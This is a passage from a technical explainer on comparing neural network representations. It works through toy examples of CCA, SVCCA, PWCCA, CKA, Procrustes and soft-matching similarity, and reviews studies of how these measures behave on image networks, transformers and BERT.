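The numbers in this small example are made up. Network A, which has a French neuron and a noun neuron, is from the earlier toy table, and network E is new.

| Token | A | E |
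|---|---|---|
| et | 5, 0 | 9, 4 |
| dog | 0, 5 | 7, 7 |
| chien | 5, 5 | 8, 3 |
| and | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A's French neuron correlates with E's two neurons at 0.71 and 0, so neuron matching finds only a moderate match for it. But subtracting E's second neuron from its first gives 5, 0, 5, 0, which is exactly the French neuron, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The only directions left are the noun neuron in A and the second neuron in E. They correlate at 0.6, which is the second canonical correlation, so the mean is 0.8.

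In practice nobody searches by trial and error. Let $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ be the covariance matrices of the two layers' neurons, and let $\Sigma_{XY}$ hold the covariances between the layers. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

$$K = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

The two inverse square roots whiten the layers, which means that they mix and rescale each layer's neurons until every direction has a variance of one. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits $K$ into a rotation for each layer, which lines up the best-matching directions, and a list of non-negative numbers, the singular values. In the example,

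$$KK^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the square roots of the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.6.

### Why CCA ignores invertible linear maps

Multiplying $X$ on the right by an invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change any canonical correlation, because the weights $A^{-1}w$ recover every weighted sum $Xw$ from the new matrix: $XA\,A^{-1}w = Xw$. CCA can therefore match a feature represented by one neuron with the same feature spread across fifty.

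CCA's weakness is its whitening step, which gives directions that hardly vary as much weight as those that vary most. If two layers of 200 neurons share 50 strong directions, and the other 150 directions in each are faint, unrelated noise, then with plenty of inputs CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 and 150 near zero. The mean is therefore about 0.25, even if the noise makes up less than 1% of each layer's variance.

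### SVCCA: dropping the faint directions first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, brought CCA to the comparison of deep networks and added a step to deal with this noise. Their procedure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, goes as follows:

1. Centre each activation matrix and take its SVD, which lists the layer's directions in order of how much they vary.
2. Keep the top directions of each layer, as many as it takes to explain 99% of its variance.
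3. Run CCA on what remains.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

In the example with 200 neurons, the second step removes the noise and the score rises from about 0.25 to 1.

Raghu and colleagues motivate the SVD step with a slightly different case. Layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C have 200 each, 50 of which match A's perfectly. B's other 150 are noise, while C's other 150 are useful. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. The SVD separates the two cases because it trims B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200. But the final average runs over the smaller layer's 50 directions, so it is 1 in both cases, and the difference shows only in the number of directions kept.

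SVCCA ignores the size of the directions it keeps, but size determines which directions it keeps, and this can change the score completely. In network D of the earlier table, the noun neuron is shrunk tenfold. Suppose that in another network, F, the French neuron is shrunk tenfold instead and the noun neuron is full-sized. An invertible map turns D into F, so both canonical correlations between them are 1. But D's French neuron has 100 times the variance of its noun neuron, or 99.01% of the total, so SVCCA drops the noun direction in D. For the same reason, it drops the French direction in F. It then compares D's French direction with F's noun direction, which are uncorrelated on these four tokens, so the score is 0.

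The score also depends on how the 99% is calculated. Variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the appendix of *SVCCA* adds up the singular values themselves. By that rule, D's French neuron accounts for only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps both directions in both networks and the score returns to 1.

Later papers have set the cut-off in other ways. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) uses a fixed 10 directions. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) runs the official SVCCA code, which by default prunes only directions below $10^{-10}$ and then averages the correlations up to a threshold of 0.98. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) instead changes the last step, replacing the mean with a sum of transformed correlations, which can exceed 1. Scores reported as SVCCA are therefore comparable across papers only if these choices match.

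After truncation, reordering the neurons, rotating them, rescaling the whole matrix by one factor, or adding a constant to a neuron still does not change the SVCCA score, because none of these changes which directions carry the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues point out that other invertible linear maps preserve the score only if they leave the retained subspace unchanged.

The loss was visible in the original experiments. Raghu and colleagues found that a batch-normalization layer scored slightly below 1 against the layer just before it, because rescaling each neuron separately had changed which directions made up the 99%. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, notes that even when a rescaling leaves a network's function exactly unchanged, plain CCA scores the rescaled copy as identical to the original but SVCCA does not. Of these methods, only plain CCA is invariant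 to every invertible linear map, although Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, describe SVCCA and its projection-weighted successor that way.

### Projection-weighted CCA

A cut-off is a blunt tool, since a direction just above it counts fully and one just below it counts for nothing. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical direction of $X$, scaled to length one, and let $x_j$ be the column of neuron $j$. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

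$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\right|$$

so a direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the layer's neurons do. Comparing D with E gives canonical correlations of 1 and 0.6 again, but now the French direction has weight 5 and the shrunken noun direction has weight 0.5. The score is 5.3/5.5, or 0.96, where the plain mean is 0.8.

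The weights come from only one layer. Taking them from E instead gives weights of 5 and 10, and a score of 0.73 for the same pair of networks. The PWCCA score also changes when the layer that supplies the weights is rotated, because a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in the formula gives the share of $X$'s variance that linear regression can predict from the neurons of $Y$.

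Morcos and colleagues found evidence for treating some directions as noise by comparing layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, in image networks and recurrent language models. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the networks' performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable through the rest of training, while the 100 least settled ones kept drifting.

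They also tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 simulated neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the directions were signal common to both sides, and the rest were noise. As the proportion of signal fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the similarity, while PWCCA stayed fairly steady and SVCCA came in between. But they had made the noise weaker than the signal, so the test shows that weighting by size works when larger directions are more important. The same weighting would give too little weight to a direction that is faint but important.

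### What the two studies found

Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network from two seeds, used SVCCA to find the directions in a layer that were most correlated across the two, and then restricted the layer's output to the top few without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons. Reaching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active.

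Keeping only the 100 neurons most involved in the top directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 directions, which suggests that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average. So the directions the two seeds shared were nearly enough for the task, and matching neurons one to one would have missed much of what they shared. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, though, and a harder task may need many more shared directions.

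Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to follow training, by comparing each layer at each step with every layer of the finished network. Except for the very top layers, layers closer to the input settled into their final form earlier. This led them to propose freeze training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. It saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images. When they compared finished networks trained from two different seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle ones less so, consistent with what Li and colleagues had seen with single filters.

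Morcos and colleagues asked when networks converge on similar solutions. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with the same randomly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. By PWCCA, all the networks were about equally similar in early layers. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were far from identical, but they were much more similar to one another than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks were no more similar to one another than to a network trained on true labels.

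Wider networks were also more similar across seeds. In groups of five networks, with layers from a quarter to seven times the default width, the distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such distances might predict accuracy without a validation set. But width varied across the groups and could affect both distance and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show whether similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same width.

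In a third experiment, they compared 200 networks that had the same design but were trained with various learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the others. Earlier work had found almost the same clusters by measuring how well networks withstand the deletion of their filters. That test doesn't use a similarity score, so the agreement is good evidence that PWCCA detected real differences between these networks.

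### When a layer is as wide as the data

The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues applies to plain CCA. Once layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some invertible matrix $A$ turns any full-rank $X$ into any other $Y$, and a score $s$ that ignores $A$ must satisfy

$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$$

for any third matrix $Z$.

The toy table has four tokens, and centring removes one dimension, so the centred activations span at most three dimensions. Three neurons fill all three unless one neuron's centred activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Any two networks whose three neurons fill this space have canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 1, even if their activations are random numbers.

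Real layers can reach this limit. A convolutional layer with 96 filters applied at 1,024 positions has 98,304 neurons if each position counts separately, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Scores also become inflated well before the limit, because chance correlations grow with the ratio of neurons to inputs. SVCCA can avoid the theorem's result only because truncation removes the invariance that the theorem assumes.

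Kornblith and colleagues then trained ten convolutional networks of the same ten-layer design from different seeds and checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. This happened 1.4% of the time with plain CCA using the mean correlation, 9.9% with SVCCA and 11.1% with PWCCA, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time. They tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none helped. Under these scores, differences between seeds can evidently outweigh differences between layers.

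The same test gave very different results on transformers. On translation models with 12 sublayers, using 75,804 tokens of text, plain CCA found the right sublayer 85–95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the activations were recorded. SVCCA found it 76–90% of the time and PWCCA 87–96%. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for wide image layers but a minor one for language models, where it is easy to collect more tokens than there are neurons. It matters even less for a single attention head with 64 or 128 columns.

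More data does not resolve the objection about scale. In those transformers, features had different scales before attention sublayers than before MLP sublayers in every seed. CCA could not detect this pattern because rescaling individual neurons never changes its score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks trained from different seeds. CCA variants remain in use elsewhere. For example, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with external properties of the speech.

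## Centered kernel alignment and Procrustes similarity

CCA compares two layers by aligning their neurons, which centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't require. CKA builds a table for each layer of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how similar the two tables are. The table's shape depends only on the number of inputs, so CKA can compare layers of different widths, and rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its table.

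Kornblith and colleagues proposed using CKA to compare neural networks in 2019, but statisticians have known its simplest form, linear CKA, as the RV coefficient since 1976.

### Linear CKA on four tokens

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from the two activation matrices, giving $X$ and $Y$.
2. In each network, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives the tables $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, with one row and one column per input.
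3. Read each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Without centring, two layers whose activations all lie far from zero would score close to 1 just because every input is similar to every other in both layers. *SOTAlign* (2026) shows that centring the columns of the activations has the same effect as centring the rows and columns of the similarity table.

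Networks A and D from the first toy table make a small example. D is a copy of A with the noun neuron shrunk tenfold. With the tokens in the order "et", "dog", "chien", "and", the centred tables are

$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & -12.5 & 0 & 0 \\ -12.5 & 12.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 12.5 & -12.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -12.5 & 12.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad K_D = \begin{pmatrix} 6.31 & -6.31 & 6.19 & -6.19 \\ -6.31 & 6.31 & -6.19 & 6.19 \\ 6.19 & -6.19 & 6.31 & -6.31 \\ -6.19 & 6.19 & -6.31 & 6.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

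In A, "et" and "chien" have a similarity of 0. In D, they are almost as similar to each other as each is to itself, because D barely encodes that only one of them is a noun. The products of matching entries add up to 631.25, and the two lists have lengths 35.36 and 25.00, so CKA is 631.25 / (35.36 × 25.00) ≈ 0.71. For A and the rotated network C, CKA is exactly 1.

There is a shortcut that avoids the big tables. By the rules for the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal),

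$$\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^{\top}XX^{\top}Y) = \lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same step applies to the denominator, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Apart from a constant factor that cancels, $X^{\top}Y$ is the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. For A and D, its only non-zero entries are 25 and 2.5, and their squares again add up to 631.25. When comparing two attention heads with 64 columns each on 100,000 tokens, $X^{\top}Y$ has 4,096 entries, while each token-by-token table has 10 billion.

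The shortcut also shows how CKA relates to neuron matching. Both start from a table that compares each neuron in one network with each neuron in the other, but matching selects the best pairs, while CKA sums the squares of all the entries.

### Other kernels and what their width changes

The dot product is only one way to score how similar two inputs are. Any such function that meets a mathematical condition (positive semi-definiteness) is a kernel, and CKA works with all of them. The usual alternative is the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

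$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The rest of the calculation stays the same, except that the centring now has to happen on the table.

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues chose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the similarities. At a fraction of 0.2, two inputs at the median distance get a similarity of about 0.000004, so only unusually close pairs affect the score. At 0.8, the same two inputs get 0.46. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) describes the kernel as turning distance into a quantity that rises and then levels off, so that all pairs beyond some distance count as about equally different.

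Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that CKA with a Gaussian kernel converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows. When $\sigma$ is large, the exponential is nearly linear in the squared distance, and centring the matrix of squared distances and multiplying it by −½ gives the centred matrix of dot products. The difference between the two scores shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$.

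How wide the Gaussian kernel must be for its score to nearly match the linear one depends on the data's eccentricity, the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, attributes this dependence to the geometry of the kernel itself. A few extreme inputs raise the eccentricity and so extend the range of widths over which the two scores can differ. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear version by default.

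### CKA as a weighted version of CCA

CKA and CCA look like quite different calculations, but they add up the same quantities. Split each layer into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions that capture as much of its variance as possible, in descending order. Let $u_i$ list where the inputs fall along the $i$-th component of $X$, scaled to length 1, and let the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ be proportional to that component's variance. Let $w_a$ and $\mu_a$ be the same for $Y$. As Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) write in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*,

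$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_a \lambda_i\,\mu_a\,\langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a \mu_a^2}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CCA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_a \langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2}{p}$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer, and CCA here means the average of the squared canonical correlations. The squared dot product $\langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2$ is the overlap between two components. CCA counts all overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variance that the two components carry.

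Networks D and F, where D has the faint noun neuron and F a faint French neuron, show how much this can matter. D's components are French, with an eigenvalue of 25, and nouns, with an eigenvalue of 0.25. F has the same components with the eigenvalues swapped. Each component in D overlaps perfectly with its match in F, so CCA is 1. But each match pairs a strong component with a faint one, so the numerator of CKA is only 2 × 25 × 0.25 = 12.5, while the denominator is 625, which gives a CKA of 0.02.

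*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA between two networks can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear map predicts one from the other perfectly. Whether D and F are "really" alike depends on whether the low-variance directions affect what the networks compute, which neither score measures. Because CKA weights directions by variance, a few directions of very high variance can also determine its score.

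### The test that made CKA popular

Kornblith and colleagues argued for CKA using the layer-matching test from the previous section, in which a layer should score highest with the layer at the same depth in a network trained from a different seed. The table gives the results on image networks for every measure they tried.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
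| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without its denominator) | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The gap between CKA and the CCA family is very large, and two other rows help explain it. Linear regression, which falls between them, weights directions by their variance in the layer it predicts, but not in the layer it predicts from. Linear HSIC weights directions by their variance in both layers but does not normalize the result, so a layer with large activations can score higher than the correct match because of its scale alone.

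*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) nevertheless drops the division and turns the same numerator into a distance between the two tables. The estimated distance approaches the same value whether the number of inputs or the number of neurons grows first, which is not generally true of CKA. However, rescaling one network's activations changes the distance.

CKA also gave sensible results where no ground truth was available. In one network with eight times the normal depth, CKA rated more than half of the layers as very similar to the last one. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped rising less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that those layers added little. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones.

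CKA had no clear lead in the test on transformers, where RBF CKA and mean squared CCA did only slightly better than the other metrics. The test checks only whether the correct layer scores higher than the others, so passing it doesn't show whether a CKA of 0.8 is high.

### Procrustes similarity

Orthogonal Procrustes similarity has the same invariances as CKA but does line the layers up. It rotates (or reflects) one centred activation matrix until it fits the other as closely as possible, and scores the fit:

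$$s(X,Y) = \max_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\ \frac{\langle X,\ YQ\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The best rotation can be computed directly from the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, $X^{\top}Y = USV^{\top}$. The numerator for a given $Q$ is the trace of $S\,V^{\top}QU$. Since $V^{\top}QU$ is a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. Choosing $Q = VU^{\top}$ reaches that maximum. If one layer is narrower, one can pad it with columns of zeros, as *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) explains, but the nuclear-norm formula works without padding.

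For A and D, the singular values are 25 and 2.5, and the score is 27.5/35.5, or 0.77, slightly above the CKA of 0.71. For D and F, the score is 0.20, ten times the CKA of 0.02. The two measures differ because CKA squares the singular values before adding them, which gives large ones more weight.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what this means for a single component. If noise of equal variance replaces component $k$ of a layer, the damaged copy scores about

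$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\qquad s \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

against the original. Suppose that a layer has two components with 80% and 20% of the variance. Destroying the smaller one lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.80 but CKA only to 0.94.

They also adjusted artificial data until its CKA and Procrustes scores against recordings from a monkey's brain reached chosen values. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could be much lower even when CKA was high. *Contravariance Theory* proves, however, that Procrustes similarity must rise as CKA approaches 1, so the two measures can diverge only below that limit.

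If both matrices have length 1, Procrustes similarity $s$ also converts into a distance, $\sqrt{2-2s}$. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other, which helps when sorting many networks into groups. Published "Procrustes" numbers come on different scales. For example, A and D have a similarity of 0.77, a distance of 0.67, and a score of 0.56 on the angle-based scale that Cloos and colleagues use.

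### Soft matching and the neurons' own axes

Replacing the rotation $Q$ with a permutation turns Procrustes into one-to-one neuron matching. Soft matching extends this to layers of different widths. Its correlation score is

$$s_{\mathrm{soft}} = \max_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of one layer and neuron $j$ of the other. The entries of $P$ are non-negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, the reciprocals of the two layers' widths. For networks A and C the score is 0.6, although CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1.

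Soft matching limits each neuron's total weight, which prevents an odd result of semi-matching. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that has a perfect match for every neuron in both. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a score of 1, which suggests that all three networks are alike, while soft matching gives 0.5.

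Khosla and Williams, who devised the soft matching score, used it to test whether the axes defined by individual neurons are meaningful. They took a layer from one image network, rotated it in small steps towards a random orientation, and computed its soft matching score with another network at each step. Rotation would not have changed CKA or Procrustes similarity, but the soft matching score was highest before any rotation and fell steadily, in both early and late layers. This held across seeds, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Individual neurons therefore match across networks more closely than chance would produce, although the result doesn't show that most neurons have close counterparts.

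### Which measures separate families of models

The layer-matching test tells measures apart by a single criterion. A comparison first released in September 2025 used another: models built and trained in the same way should score as more similar than models that were not. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, took 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them into families by design and by whether the training used labels. For each measure they calculated

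$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

from the means and variances of the scores within and between families. A $d'$ of 4 means that the two averages lie four typical standard deviations apart.

| Measure | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
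| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Like CKA, it compares two tables that hold a value for each pair of inputs, but in RSA the values measure dissimilarity. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that the two methods are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, which helps explain their nearly equal results. Without that step, their results can differ. Cloos and colleagues found, for example, that two common versions of RSA were mostly independent of CKA.

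Among the methods that fit one layer to another, separation got worse as the fit got more flexible, from soft matching through Procrustes to regression. Flexibility can't fully explain the results, because CKA and Procrustes similarity are unaffected by the same changes and still differ in separation by almost a full point. Part of that gap may come from how the Procrustes fit was scored. After finding the best rotation, Wu, Saha and colleagues averaged the correlations of individual neurons on held-out images, so every neuron counted equally, whereas CKA gives most weight to directions of high variance.

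They also merged all the measures using similarity network fusion, a technique from genomics, and reached a $d'$ of 12.42. The technique strengthens links between near neighbours that several measures agree on, and this strengthening probably accounts for some of the increase.

A measure with a low $d'$ may still be working correctly. If models of every family hold the same information in a form that a linear map can read, a measure of that information should rate them all as similar. Wu, Saha and colleagues leave open whether this explains the weak results of regression and CCA. For matching components, it is more useful to consider which changes leave a component's function intact, since a good score should ignore those changes and few others. The table compares the measures so far on this basis, with most of the invariances taken from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Every measure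 in it also ignores a constant added to a neuron's activations.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Weight of each direction | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation matching | Reordering; rescaling any neuron | Every neuron equal | Single MLP neurons |
| Soft matching (correlation score) | Reordering; rescaling any neuron | Every neuron equal | The neurons of whole layers, including layers of different widths |
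| Procrustes similarity | Rotation; uniform rescaling | Grows with variance | The residual stream; a head's written output |
| Linear CKA | Rotation; uniform rescaling | Grows with the square of variance | The same, and finding corresponding layers |
| RBF CKA | Rotation; uniform rescaling if the width follows the median distance | Depends on the width | Layers where it matters which inputs lie close together |
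| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | All equal | A head's inner output, given far more tokens than columns |
| SVCCA | Rotation; uniform rescaling | Equal above the cut-off, none below | Layers whose faint directions are noise |
| PWCCA | Reordering and uniform rescaling of the layer that supplies the weights; any invertible linear map of the other | Grows with its share of one layer's activity | Layers with a clear reference side, such as a finished network |

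## How a few dominant directions can decide the score

Take two components whose activations have ten directions each. One direction is common to both and has a variance of 100. The other nine in each component have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with everything in the other component. The measures disagree wildly about this pair:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, 90% cut-off | 1/1 | 1.00 |
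| Linear CKA | 10,000/10,009 | 0.999 |
| Procrustes similarity | 100/109 | 0.92 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Mean CCA | 1/10 | 0.10 |

The cross-covariance between the two components has a single non-zero entry, 100. CKA squares it and divides by 100² + 9 × 1², so the nine private directions add only 9 to a denominator of about 10,000. Procrustes similarity uses unsquared values, so the same nine directions add 9 to a denominator of about 100. CCA gives one correlation of 1 and nine of 0.

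The total variance is 109, and the shared direction accounts for 91.7% of it. SVCCA with a 90% cut-off therefore keeps only that direction. A 99% cut-off requires a variance of at least 107.9, so it keeps the shared direction and eight private ones.

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. Mean CCA gives the fraction of directions that have a counterpart, and SVCCA gives the same fraction among the directions above the cut-off. Procrustes similarity here gives the share of the variance that a rotation can align. CKA measures whether the same inputs resemble each other in both components, and in this example one direction determines almost all of those resemblances.

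*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes the difference between CKA and CCA in terms of readouts. The comparison assigns a random target value to every input, fits a weighted sum of each component's activations to those values, and measures how well the two fits agree, averaged over many sets of targets. If the fit penalises large weights, the normalised agreement is linear CKA. Each direction then contributes in proportion to its variance, so the shared direction counts 100 times as much as any other. If the fit penalises large outputs instead, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation, which is also 0.10 here. CKA is therefore the better choice if later layers can use only what is easy to read out.

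The number of faint directions matters too. With 767 private directions instead of nine, CKA is still 0.93, but Procrustes similarity falls to 0.12.

### Testing the measures on BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked which similarity measure to believe when measures disagree. They argued that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

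The specificity test used five pairs of BERT base models, which have 12 layers of 768 neurons. The models in each pair differed only in their seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model, so changing the seed had a larger effect than even large differences in depth. Under CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five apart.

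The sensitivity test deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared the damaged layer with the original. A measure registered the damage once the distance exceeded its usual distance between two seeds. Meanwhile, a simple classifier tried to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left of the layer. It began at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the last layer:

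| Measure | Components deleted before it registered | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA thus did not detect the loss of all but about 23 of the 768 components. Ding and colleagues make a stronger claim elsewhere in the paper, that CKA misses changes outside the top ten. The ten-direction example shows why, since deleting all nine small directions leaves a CKA of 0.9996 with the original and a Procrustes similarity of 0.96.

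Both tests rely on intuition about which changes should matter, so Ding and colleagues also measured how well each distance tracks differences in behaviour. They took the most accurate network in a set as the reference and recorded every other network's distance from it and difference in accuracy. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that more distant networks always differ more in accuracy.

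| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer depth | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
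| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes came first in only one row but was rarely far behind. Its average of 0.58 was slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. The averages don't show where CKA fails. In the fourth row, all three measures scored between 0.62 and 0.66 in layers 6 and 7, but in the last layer CKA fell to 0.19, while Procrustes scored 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57.

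The fourth row also complicates the specificity test. Those models differed only in the seed of their final training stage, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A measure that ignored all differences between seeds would therefore miss some real ones. Every measure did poorly in the last two rows. CKA and Procrustes also did poorly in a similar test on image networks shown corrupted photographs, where both had correlations of about 0.06.

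### High scores without the relevant information

Whereas Ding and colleagues removed information and measured the drop in scores, Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains. At each step they checked how well the artificial data predicted each principal component of the recordings. They also tested whether a classifier could predict from the artificial data what the monkey was seeing or doing, such as whether it was attending to the colour or the motion of dots.

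The artificial data acquired the top component first, whichever measure was optimised. The smaller components followed fairly early under an angle-based Procrustes score, but under CKA they appeared only when the score was already high. For the frontal eye field recordings, the classifier never did as well on the artificial data as on the real data, even when CKA was near 1. Ordinary linear regression failed in the same way.

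The score at which the information appeared varied with the dataset. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8. Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance in each component, and the components appeared at nearly the same scores. The distribution of variance therefore largely determines what a given score guarantees. They acknowledge that the optimisation method may also have affected the order in which the components appeared, but the direction of that order agrees with their formulas for CKA and Procrustes.

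### When a few inputs create the direction

A direction can also dominate because a few inputs lie far from the rest. If this happens in only one of the two networks, it can push the score down instead of up. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer's centred activations with a copy in which a group of inputs $S$ had moved a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

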